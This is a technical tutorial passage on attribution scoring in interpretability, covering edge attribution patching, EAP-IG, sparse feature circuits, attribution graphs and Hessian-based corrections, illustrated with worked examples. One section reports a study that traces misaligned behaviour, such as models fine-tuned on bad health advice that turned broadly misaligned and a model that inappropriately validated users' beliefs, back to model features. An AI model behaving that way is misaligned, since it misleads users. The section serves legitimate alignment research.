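In the four-neuron network from earlier sections, replacing the clean activation of h₁ with its corrupted one lowers M by 8 through g₁ and raises it by 2 through g₂, for a net decrease of 6. Scoring the two connections separately shows both effects, which a single score for h₁ would combine. We can also divide the effect of a layer's output vector among its entries or among other directions, and the scores depend on which we choose.

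### Scoring an edge

An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a transformer's computational graph with attention heads and MLPs as its nodes. Because the residual stream carries the sum of all earlier outputs, each component has an edge to every later one and to the logits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into attention heads. Heads receive so many because each has three separate inputs, for the queries and keys that determine where it attends and the values that supply the information it copies.

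To patch an edge, we replace the sender's output in the input of one receiver and leave it unchanged for all the others. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of this for every edge at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from u to v the score

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of M at the input of v)

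with the gradient taken in the clean run. This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching for single components. Hanna and colleagues write the formula for a loss equal to −M, which reverses the sign.

The table applies the method to the small network, starting from h₁ and h₂. Here we must also multiply by the connection's weight, which in a transformer is part of the receiver.

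| Edge | Change in sender | Weight | Gradient at receiver's input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ → g₁ | −2 | 1 | 4 | −8 |
| h₂ → g₁ | +2 | −1 | 4 | −8 |
| h₁ → g₂ | −2 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| h₂ → g₂ | +2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| g₁ → M | −2 | 4 | 1 | −8 |
| g₂ → M | +2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

All six scores equal the true effects in this case. The scores of the two edges leaving h₁ add up to −6, the attribution patching score of h₁. In any network, the scores of the edges leaving a component add up to that component's score, because the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients passed back along those edges.

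An edge score can also be read as a score for a parameter. If the replacement is zero instead of a corrupted activation, the edge from h₁ to g₁ has a gradient times activation of 3 × 1 × 4 = 12. The gradient of M with respect to the weight is 3 × 4 = 12, and multiplying it by the weight of 1 also gives 12. The two products always agree, because shrinking a weight has the same effect as shrinking the signal that passes through it. We can therefore score any group of weights as one component by summing gradient times weight over the group. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so a weight's score sums over all positions, while edge scores can be computed separately for each position.

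The estimates are much less accurate in a real transformer than in this example. Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found an R² of only 0.27. The scores still identified edges from circuits that people had found by hand, and did so better than Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) on two of three tasks. ACDC works backwards from the output and patches each edge in turn. So the scores can be useful for choosing edges even when they are poor estimates of the effects.

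### From ranked edges to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of components and edges that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Syed and colleagues obtain one by keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores. To test it, one runs the network on the clean input, except that every edge outside the circuit carries its sender's output from the corrupted run. Edges inside the circuit carry what their senders compute during this mixed run. The circuit's faithfulness is the resulting output score, rescaled as for activation patching so that 0 is the corrupted score and 1 is the clean score.

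In the small network, the three edges with scores of −8 form a circuit from h₁ and h₂ through g₁ to the output. In this circuit, g₁ has its clean value of 2, while the output receives g₂'s corrupted value of 7. M is therefore 4 × 2 − 7 = 1, and the faithfulness is (1 + 7)/10 = 0.8.

Adding the edge with the next largest score, h₂ → g₂, makes no difference because the circuit does not include the edge from g₂ to the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid such dead ends with a greedy search. It starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. They then remove components that receive no input from within the circuit.

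In our example, the search adds g₂ → M and then h₂ → g₂. With these five edges, M is 5 and the faithfulness is 1.2. Adding the sixth edge, h₁ → g₂, lowers the faithfulness to 1. The circuit does better than the whole network without this edge because replacing the corrupted activation of h₁ with the clean one along it moves the output away from the clean answer. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score to include components that reduce performance, since these are part of how the network behaves.

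Researchers must choose how many edges to keep. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, describes a binary search for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness. The search can miss the smallest set if adding edges sometimes lowers faithfulness, as in the example above.

Leaving out a single edge can also make a circuit unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave a low score to an edge the task depends on, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected also had no inputs in the circuit, so removing unconnected components from the circuits of 100 and 200 edges left nothing. The circuits remained completely unfaithful up to 1,000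 edges.

### Averaging gradients for edges

EAP takes its gradient only in the clean run, so it has the problem with flat regions described earlier. It fails completely when the output score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and original predictions, which is a popular choice. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero when they are identical, so it is at its minimum in the clean run. The gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

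Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. The result, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and save the output of every component in both runs.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, moving from corrupted to clean in m equal steps. The last blend is the clean prompt itself.
3. Do a forward and a backward pass for each blend, and save the gradient at the input of every component.
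4. Average the m gradients at each input.
5. For each edge, multiply the average gradient at the receiver by the total change in the sender's output, entry by entry, and add up the products.

With m = 1 the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 after finding that three or more steps gave similar circuits on three tasks. They suggest that so few steps may be enough because a clean prompt and its corrupted version are much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

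EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is generally not exact for hidden units. Despite its name, it does not give the integrated gradients of a hidden layer. The earlier function, with y = x² and output min(y, 1/4), shows how EAP-IG differs from conductance. Let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and consider the edge from y to the output.

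| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | −0.4 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | −0.5 |
| Conductance | −0.25 |
| True effect of patching | −0.25 |

EAP misses the edge, while EAP-IG finds it but overstates its effect, increasingly so with more steps. The edge is the only route to the output, so a complete method would have to give it a score of −0.25. EAP-IG scores are therefore not complete in general. Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG scores were not consistently closer than EAP scores to true patching effects, even though the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful.

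The intermediate points on EAP-IG's path may not matter much. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, and EAP-IG clearly beat this on only one of six tasks. Most of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP seems to come from not relying on the clean run's gradient alone.

### Scores for learned features

Individual neurons and heads often respond to many unrelated things, so a high score may say little about what the network is doing. A sparse autoencoder offers different units. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

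x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises feature activations, so only a few features are active on any input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. The features left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

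Marks and colleagues treat the feature activations and the error as components of the model. Since x depends linearly on fᵢ, the gradient of M with respect to fᵢ is the dot product of the gradient with respect to x and the direction vᵢ. The simplest score for a feature is this gradient times the change in fᵢ. The error is a vector, so its score is the dot product of the gradient with respect to x and the change in the error.

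In the following example, x has two entries and the three features are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3.2, 4) in the clean run and (2, 0.1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient in the clean run is (1, −0.5).

| Unit | Clean | Corrupted | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 3.2 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Second neuron | 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | +1.95 |
| Feature v₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
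| Feature v₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Feature v₃ | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Error | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (1, −0.5) | −0.25 |

The neuron scores add up to 0.75, and so do the feature and error scores combined. But the first neuron and the feature v₁ have scores of opposite sign, even though they point in the same direction. The neuron's value of 3.2 in the clean run came almost entirely from v₃, so its decrease reflects the loss of v₃ as well as the addition of v₁.

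Marks and colleagues found that single-gradient scores were accurate for most features and errors, but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. So they used integrated gradients with ten points, moving the activations of one sublayer (such as an MLP's output) in a straight line between their two values. (The printed formula leaves out the division by ten.) If only one feature moved, its score would approach the exact effect of patching it as the number of points grew. When all the units of a sublayer move together, their scores instead approach values that add up to the effect of patching the whole sublayer. The method needs ten separate passes for each sublayer, because changing an earlier sublayer also changes those after it. EAP-IG needs only m passes for the whole model.

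### What feature circuits achieved

To build a circuit, Marks and colleagues keep the features and errors whose absolute scores exceed a threshold, then do the same for the edges between them. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these units accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison gives features an advantage, because each error unit can carry a whole vector of information that the features don't explain. Performance fell severely when the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream.

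One circuit examined in detail handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. A high threshold kept the circuit readable by limiting it to 86 units, but these had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the circuit leaves out most of what produces the behaviour.

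The circuits were more convincing as a tool for editing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They computed a circuit of 67 features for its predictions, judged by hand that 55 were unrelated to profession, and set those to zero. The table shows accuracy (in percent) on a balanced set of men and women in both professions. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the second column.

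| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The feature edit used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The neuron edit used the balanced set to choose what to remove, but still did much worse. This is good evidence that the scores found features that the classifier relied on and that people could recognise. However, editing requires only the right list of features, not an understanding of how they work together.

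An independent replication on GPT-2 small looked for that understanding and did not find it. For each of five prompts, the replicators examined the feature with the highest score for the next token. Only two of these features had a meaning that matched the token the model predicted, such as a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C". Even for those two, most of the features feeding into them had no clear meaning. Five prompts judged by eye are weak evidence against the method in general. But the result is consistent with the low faithfulness of the readable circuit in Pythia-70M, and it suggests that finding relevant features is not enough to explain a prediction.

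### From a behaviour to a feature

For some purposes, finding the right feature is enough. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the features behind unwanted behaviour in OpenAI models. They call features latents, and typically use an autoencoder with two million of them, far too many to test one by one. Here M is the log-probability of a completion that the model wrote itself. For an activation a at one token of the prompt, a feature with direction d gets the score

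(gradient of M · d) × ((a − average a) · d)

This score estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation along d were replaced by its average over many prompts. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the corresponding score for a second completion of the prompt, one that does not show the behaviour. This reduces the influence of what the two completions have in common.

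In the first test, the researchers used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which also made it behave badly on other topics. They computed the scores from 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and selected the 100 features whose scores differed most between the two. They then steered models by adding or subtracting each feature's direction and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. More of these features could steer models towards or away from misalignment than in a comparison set of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. A second test, using 148 pairs and a model that validated users' beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result. The top feature was the same in both tests and seems to represent provocative or extreme language.

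Steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but not that it produced the original completions. The formula also simplifies by using the projection of a onto d instead of the feature's own activation. In the two-neuron example, the clean activation has a projection of 3.2 onto v₁ even though that feature is inactive. A feature can therefore score highly because a similar direction was active.

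### Attribution graphs

In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues changed the model so that the effects between features become linear. They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs through sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With only the transcoder in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases.

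Two steps make the match with the original network exact for a particular prompt. The first adds error terms equal to the transcoder's errors on that prompt. The second freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. An attention head with frozen weights outputs a fixed weighted sum of the vectors it reads, and a frozen normalisation step divides by a constant, so both are linear in their inputs. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function.

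In the earlier LayerNorm example, the vector (3, 4) gave an output of 0.6, but gradient times activation added up to zero. If we freeze the length at 5, the output is the first entry divided by 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0), and gradient times activation adds up to 0.6, the whole output. But the second entry then has no effect on the output, whereas setting it to zero without freezing the length would raise the output to 1.

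An edge from feature s to feature t then has the weight

(activation of s) × (derivative of the input of t with respect to the activation of s)

where the derivative covers only the linear routes between the two and stops at all other features. Because these routes are linear, the edges entering a feature add up exactly to its input before the activation function. This makes the scores complete at every feature of the modified model, without a path of gradients.

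A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges entering each feature so that they add up to 1, and call the resulting matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

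where I is the identity matrix. With their default settings, keeping only the most influential nodes reduced their number about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Since the matrix ignores signs, two paths that cancel in the model both count as influential.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the predicted token, through features that promote each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs can show what information moved between positions, but not why the heads attended where they did.

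The modified model matches the original exactly on the prompt, but it may respond differently to changes. When the researchers ablated features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. The two models' responses to the same perturbations were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore provide hypotheses to test by intervention, and the researchers use them this way.

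Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later collected replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Should scores depend on the coordinates?

Autoencoders and transcoders learn their directions, but there may also be a principled way to divide credit within a layer. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about integrated gradients, argues that hidden layers have no privileged basis. Their activations are vectors, which we can describe equally well with any set of axes. If we rotate the axes and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, the network computes the same function. The post concludes that an attribution method should behave sensibly under such rotations.

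It requires that if the baseline is zero and we choose axes so that the first points along the activation vector, that axis should receive all the credit, because the activation has no component along the others. For example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) if the first new axis points along (0.6, 0.8). Integrated gradients along a straight line through the layer meets this requirement, because the coordinate along the second new axis stays at zero all the way. If the path instead changes the first neuron and then the second, it passes through (3, 0), where the coordinate along the second new axis is −2.4. That axis can then receive credit although its activation is zero at both ends of the path.

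Apollo Research shows that among path methods, only the straight line always meets this requirement. Several of the methods described so far fail either this condition or completeness, which we can check with the earlier examples:

| Method | No credit for a direction that did not change | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient × change | Yes | No |
| Average gradient × total change, as in EAP-IG | Yes | No |
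| Conductance | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, straight line through the layer | Yes | Yes |

Even with integrated gradients, the scores of individual neurons depend on the choice of axes. If the average gradient for the activation (3, 4) is (1, −0.5), the two neurons score 3 and −2. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the activation, the scores become 1 and 0. Only their sum stays the same, so the argument for integrated gradients supports a particular integration path but doesn't determine which directions to score.

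Apollo Research acknowledges a related problem in the discussion below the post. For a single input, the relevant direction is always the direction of the activation itself, so we need many inputs to find directions that the network reuses. The post combines scores over a dataset by taking their root mean square, which prevents cancellation but gives up completeness. It also offers no principled choice of baseline. For example, using each layer's average activation is inconsistent across layers, because a layer's average output generally differs from its output for the average input. One commenter rejects the whole approach because he sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline or to require completeness.

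### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The premise that no basis is privileged holds for the residual stream and for the output of an MLP, but not for the neurons inside the MLP. Each neuron applies its activation function separately, so rotating the axes before this step and back afterwards changes the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

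*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction biased earlier comparisons against neurons. Those comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues, treated the entries of vectors such as the MLP's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations inside the MLPs as neurons. With integrated gradients, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features.

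A different score, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It multiplies the activation, or its change, by a gradient from a backward pass that treats attention weights, normalisation and part of each activation function as constants. About 200 neurons chosen this way reproduced nearly all of the model's performance when everything else was set to its average activation, and ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of it. The circuits were evaluated on the original model, so the changes to the backward pass affected only which neurons were selected. Much of the apparent advantage of features in this task therefore came from which neurons and scores they were compared with. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and require no extra training.

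Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had studied with transcoder features. They used scoring to select 257 neurons for this question, then picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

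A small circuit can still be hard to understand, and the 23 neurons were less than a tenth of those selected. The connections are even harder to understand. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the agreement task and needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8. They list the number of neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit as a limitation and call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

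## Errors from curvature and how to correct them

A single gradient gives a linear estimate of how the output score changes, so the estimate is inaccurate when the score curves between an activation and its replacement. Second derivatives measure this curvature at the starting point, and we can use them to estimate and correct the error.

### The second-order term

When the activation a is a vector, M has one second derivative for every pair of entries. Together they form a square matrix H, the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient at entry i changes as entry j increases. With one more term, the Taylor expansion becomes

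M(a+d) − M(a) = gradient · d + ½ d·H·d + remainder

where d·H·d means multiplying H by d and then taking the dot product with d. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its leading error is ½ d·H·d. Halving d makes this term four times smaller and the remainder about eight times smaller. For small enough changes, the second-order term therefore accounts for almost all of the error.

We can apply the correction to the earlier LayerNorm example, where M is the first entry of a vector after rescaling to length 1. At (3, 4), the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and the rows of H are (−0.0461, 0.0026) and (0.0026, 0.0221). For the small change d = (0.4, −0.3), H·d is (−0.0192, −0.0056) and d·H·d is −0.006. Adding half of d·H·d to the first-order estimate of 0.08 gives 0.077, which matches the true change to three decimal places.

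A residual stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so its H has about 590,000, and computing them all would take 768 extra backward passes. But the correction only needs H·d, a Hessian-vector product, which takes one:

1. Do a backward pass to get the gradient at a, and keep a record of this computation so that it can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with d, treating d as a constant. The result is a single number.
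3. Do a second backward pass from this number. Its gradient with respect to a is H·d.
4. Take the dot product with d, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

Zhang and Wang use this procedure to correct attribution patching. In an appendix, they say that two backward passes are enough for all components, because one can change every component at once and split the joint product between them. This generally gives the wrong correction for individual components, because the joint product includes interactions between their changes. An accurate correction needs a separate product for each component. Suppose M = a₁ × a₂, and both activations go from 1 to 0. Replacing either one alone lowers M by 1, so the first-order estimate of −1 is exact, but the joint product would add 0.5 to each estimate. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with 1,152 attention heads, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that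 the combined size of a head's interactions with the other heads was typically 77 times its own second-order term.

### Splitting a large change into steps

The correction can also make an estimate worse. For the larger change in the LayerNorm example, d = (1, −7), the first-order estimate is 0.8 and the second-order term is 0.5. Adding them gives 1.3, but M rises by only 0.2. This happens because H describes the curvature only at (3, 4), and the output score bends the other way further along the path.

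Zhang and Wang correct the error by dividing d into K equal steps, computing a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adding up the results. With five steps, the estimate in the LayerNorm example is 0.205.

The function M(a) = a³ shows how quickly the error falls. When a goes from 1 to 0, M changes by −1. At a = 1, the gradient is 3 and the second derivative is 6.

| Method | Estimate | Size of error |
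|---|---|---|
| First-order | −3 | 2 |
| Corrected, 1 step | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected, 2 steps | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Corrected, 5 steps | −0.96 | 0.04 |

A step of size s changes a³ by 3a²s + 3as² + s³. The gradient gives the first term and the correction gives the second, so each step is off by s³. With K steps of −1/K, the errors add up to 1/K² in size.

Averaging plain gradients can be just as efficient if the points are well placed. With ten backward passes, five corrected steps leave an error of 0.04, while averaging the gradients at the midpoints of ten equal intervals leaves an error of 0.0025. We should therefore not expect the second-order method to be much more accurate than integrated gradients for the same amount of computation.

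### When second derivatives do not help

Zhang and Wang's guarantee assumes that M is smooth enough for H to exist all along the straight line from a to a + d and to change by at most L times the distance moved. The remaining error is then at most L‖d‖³/6 after one corrected step and L‖d‖³/(6K²) after K steps, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. For a³, L is 6 and ‖d‖ is 1, so the bounds equal the errors in the table.

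The saturated unit, min(y, 1) at y = 2, breaks this assumption. Setting y to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient and the second derivative at y = 2 are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it does not exist. With K steps, the method therefore only adds up plain gradients, and the error falls as 1/K instead of 1/K². The correction changes no estimate in any network made of linear pieces. In the four-neuron network, for example, the estimated effect of setting h₁ to zero stays at −9 instead of −5.

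Most language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, but smoothness alone does not solve the problem. The function 1 − ln(1 + e^(10(1−y)))/10 is a smooth version of min(y, 1). Changing y from 2 to 0 still lowers the function by 1, but the first-order estimate of this change is −0.0001 and the corrected estimate is −0.001. The assumption holds here, but L is almost 10, so the error bound is about 13.

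Zhang and Wang checked the bound on real models by estimating L from three points on each path. It held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss the sharpest changes in H. In GPT-2 small, the failures were concentrated in the first layer.

### A score for unreliable estimates

To decide which estimates to trust, Zhang and Wang compare the size of the correction with the size of the estimate:

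reliability score = |d·H·d| / (2 |gradient · d|)

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the LayerNorm example, the score is 0.04 for the small change and 0.63 for the large one. For a³, the score is 1, while the actual error is two thirds of the estimate. The score and this fraction agree closely only if the remainder is small.

For the saturated unit, the score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang would flag this unit because they count a component with an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. They would also flag the smooth version, because its score is 10. The score can therefore detect some cases of saturation that the one-step correction cannot repair.

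In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. This included 89% of the components with a relative error above 50% (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large (the precision). These figures imply that such errors occurred in about 16% of all components and about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that a component's error is not this large, but a high score is mainly a reason to check.

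Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the flagged components. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head with 28% of the computation. However, the score already contains d·H·d, so once it is computed, the one-step correction takes almost no extra computation. The reported saving seems to leave out the computation needed for the scores. Flagging can still save computation if the next step is computationally heavy, such as a correction with many steps or an exact measurement.

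### How large the errors are

The accuracy of attribution patching depends strongly on the type of component. The table shows the median relative errors, in percent, that Zhang and Wang found for Pythia-410M when they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random one.

| Component | First-order | Corrected, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
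| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Residual stream | 45.4 | 13.6 |

GPT-2 small gave figures similar to those above, both for heads and for the residual stream. This fits Nanda's earlier finding that the estimate works for heads but not for the residual stream. The error also depends on the replacement used. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% with a random token, 16.1% with activations from another prompt, and 18.3% with zeros.

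The effects of sparse autoencoder features were easy to estimate even without the correction. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the uncorrected estimates for about 2,500 features in each of two layers had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. The correction reduced their average error by more than 80%.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a change, and not from the curvature of the component's own activation function f. Their evidence is that f″, the second derivative of f, had a correlation of only 0.04 with the second derivative of M, and that using f″ for the correction produced errors above 750%. But by the chain rule, the second derivative of M at a neuron's input z is

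(gradient of M at the neuron's output) × f″(z) + f′(z)² × (second derivative of M at the neuron's output)

The activation function's contribution is the entire first term, which includes a gradient as well as f″. This gradient varies in size and sign between neurons, so f″ alone could be a poor predictor of the error even if the first term caused most of it.

The table suggests that for neurons it does. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value. The two estimates of that effect differ only in whether they approximate f by a straight line, and the one that does has an error about eight times larger. Zhang and Wang's explanation may still be right for attention heads.

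### The five most important heads

The median error can be small even when the errors for the most important components are large. Zhang and Wang therefore also averaged the absolute errors for the five heads with the largest true effects and divided by the range of the true effects. M was the log-probability of the correct next token, and the models had between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results in percent. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time and uses ten points, which takes as many backward passes as five corrected steps.

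| Model and task | First-order | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
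| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, five steps removed most of the error. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled it, as in the LayerNorm example with the large change, and five steps brought it only slightly below the uncorrected value. At equal cost, five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of the nine combinations where both ran, and the five-step correction won the other two. (GIM, a method that changes the backward pass, was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings.)

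The paper says that one step reduces the error of the top five heads by 72–90%, but in its results that range matches the reductions in the median error over all heads. For the top five heads, the error rose in one of the 14 combinations of model and task and fell by 4–62% in 12. In the last, Greater-Than on Gemma-2-2B, it fell by 92%, but the paper also says that this model's tokenization of numbers is incompatible with the task.

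The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction both move each head alone along a straight line, so both should approach the head's exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma-2-2B, however, both are about 40% off, even though they agree with each other to within 0.1 points. Two different approximations would be unlikely to agree this well if they were still far from converging, so the remaining error may come from a difference between what they estimate and what the patching experiment measured. The paper does not investigate this.

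A better estimate can change which heads a researcher examines. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, part of the known IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One corrected step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it. Such changes were the exception on this task, and the overall ranking of heads hardly changed. The correction mainly helped with heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

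### EAP-GP: choosing a different path

Another approach keeps averaging first derivatives but chooses better points at which to compute them. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined the straight path that EAP-IG follows between the clean and corrupted runs. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that points in these flat regions make the scores less accurate, so they replace the straight line with a path that depends on the model.

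The path starts at the clean activation. At each step, they compute the squared difference between the model's output at the current point and its output with the corrupted activation. They then move the activation in the direction that reduces this difference fastest:

next point = current point − g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the squared difference. After five steps, they average the gradients of the loss along the path and multiply by the total change in the sender's activation, as in EAP-IG.

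This design is questionable because a flat region is a real part of how the output responds, so a correct average includes it. For min(y, 1), a path from 2 to 0 that avoided the flat half would have an average gradient of 1 and give −2 instead of the true effect of −1. The rule also gives no direction at y = 2, because g is zero there. In a smooth network g is rarely exactly zero, so even a tiny gradient gives a full step once it is divided by its length. But every step then has length 1 regardless of the distance to the corrupted activation, so the formula doesn't ensure that the path ends there.

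Even so, EAP-GP did well in the original experiments, which measured the faithfulness of circuits and not the accuracy of individual scores. With 97.5% of the edges removed from GPT-2 small, its IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. This was its largest improvement on that task. With 98.1% removed, EAP-GP and EAP-IG were almost equal at about 65%. EAP-GP also led on subject-verb agreement (96.1% against 84.6%) and on naming the category a word belongs to (67.2% against 55.6%). The results for Greater-Than are inconsistent. In one table EAP-GP leads EAP-IG by 99.8% to 97.6%, but in another it trails by 98.98% to 99.45% at the same circuit size.

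Two later studies got much worse results:

- *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the methods on a standard model and an adversarially trained one. EAP-IG did better on both IOI and Greater-Than in both models. On IOI, the area under EAP-GP's faithfulness curve was negative (−0.97 and −0.70), so its circuits were on average further from the clean answer than the corrupted run. Building the circuits with a greedy search did not change the outcome.
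- *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, selected whole components for IOI in GPT-2 small and set all the others to zero. Faithfulness was 0.217 for EAP-GP, 0.698 for EAP-IG and 0.883 for EAP. EAP-GP did recover slightly more of the known heads, 67% compared with 60% for the other two.

These studies built and tested circuits somewhat differently, and the second used a single random seed, so they do not refute the original numbers. But they make it doubtful that EAP-GP is a general improvement on EAP-IG.

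### Guided-AP: learning the errors from exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang estimate the errors without derivatives. Their method, Guided-AP, measures the true effects of a few components by activation patching and uses the errors found there to correct the estimates for the rest.

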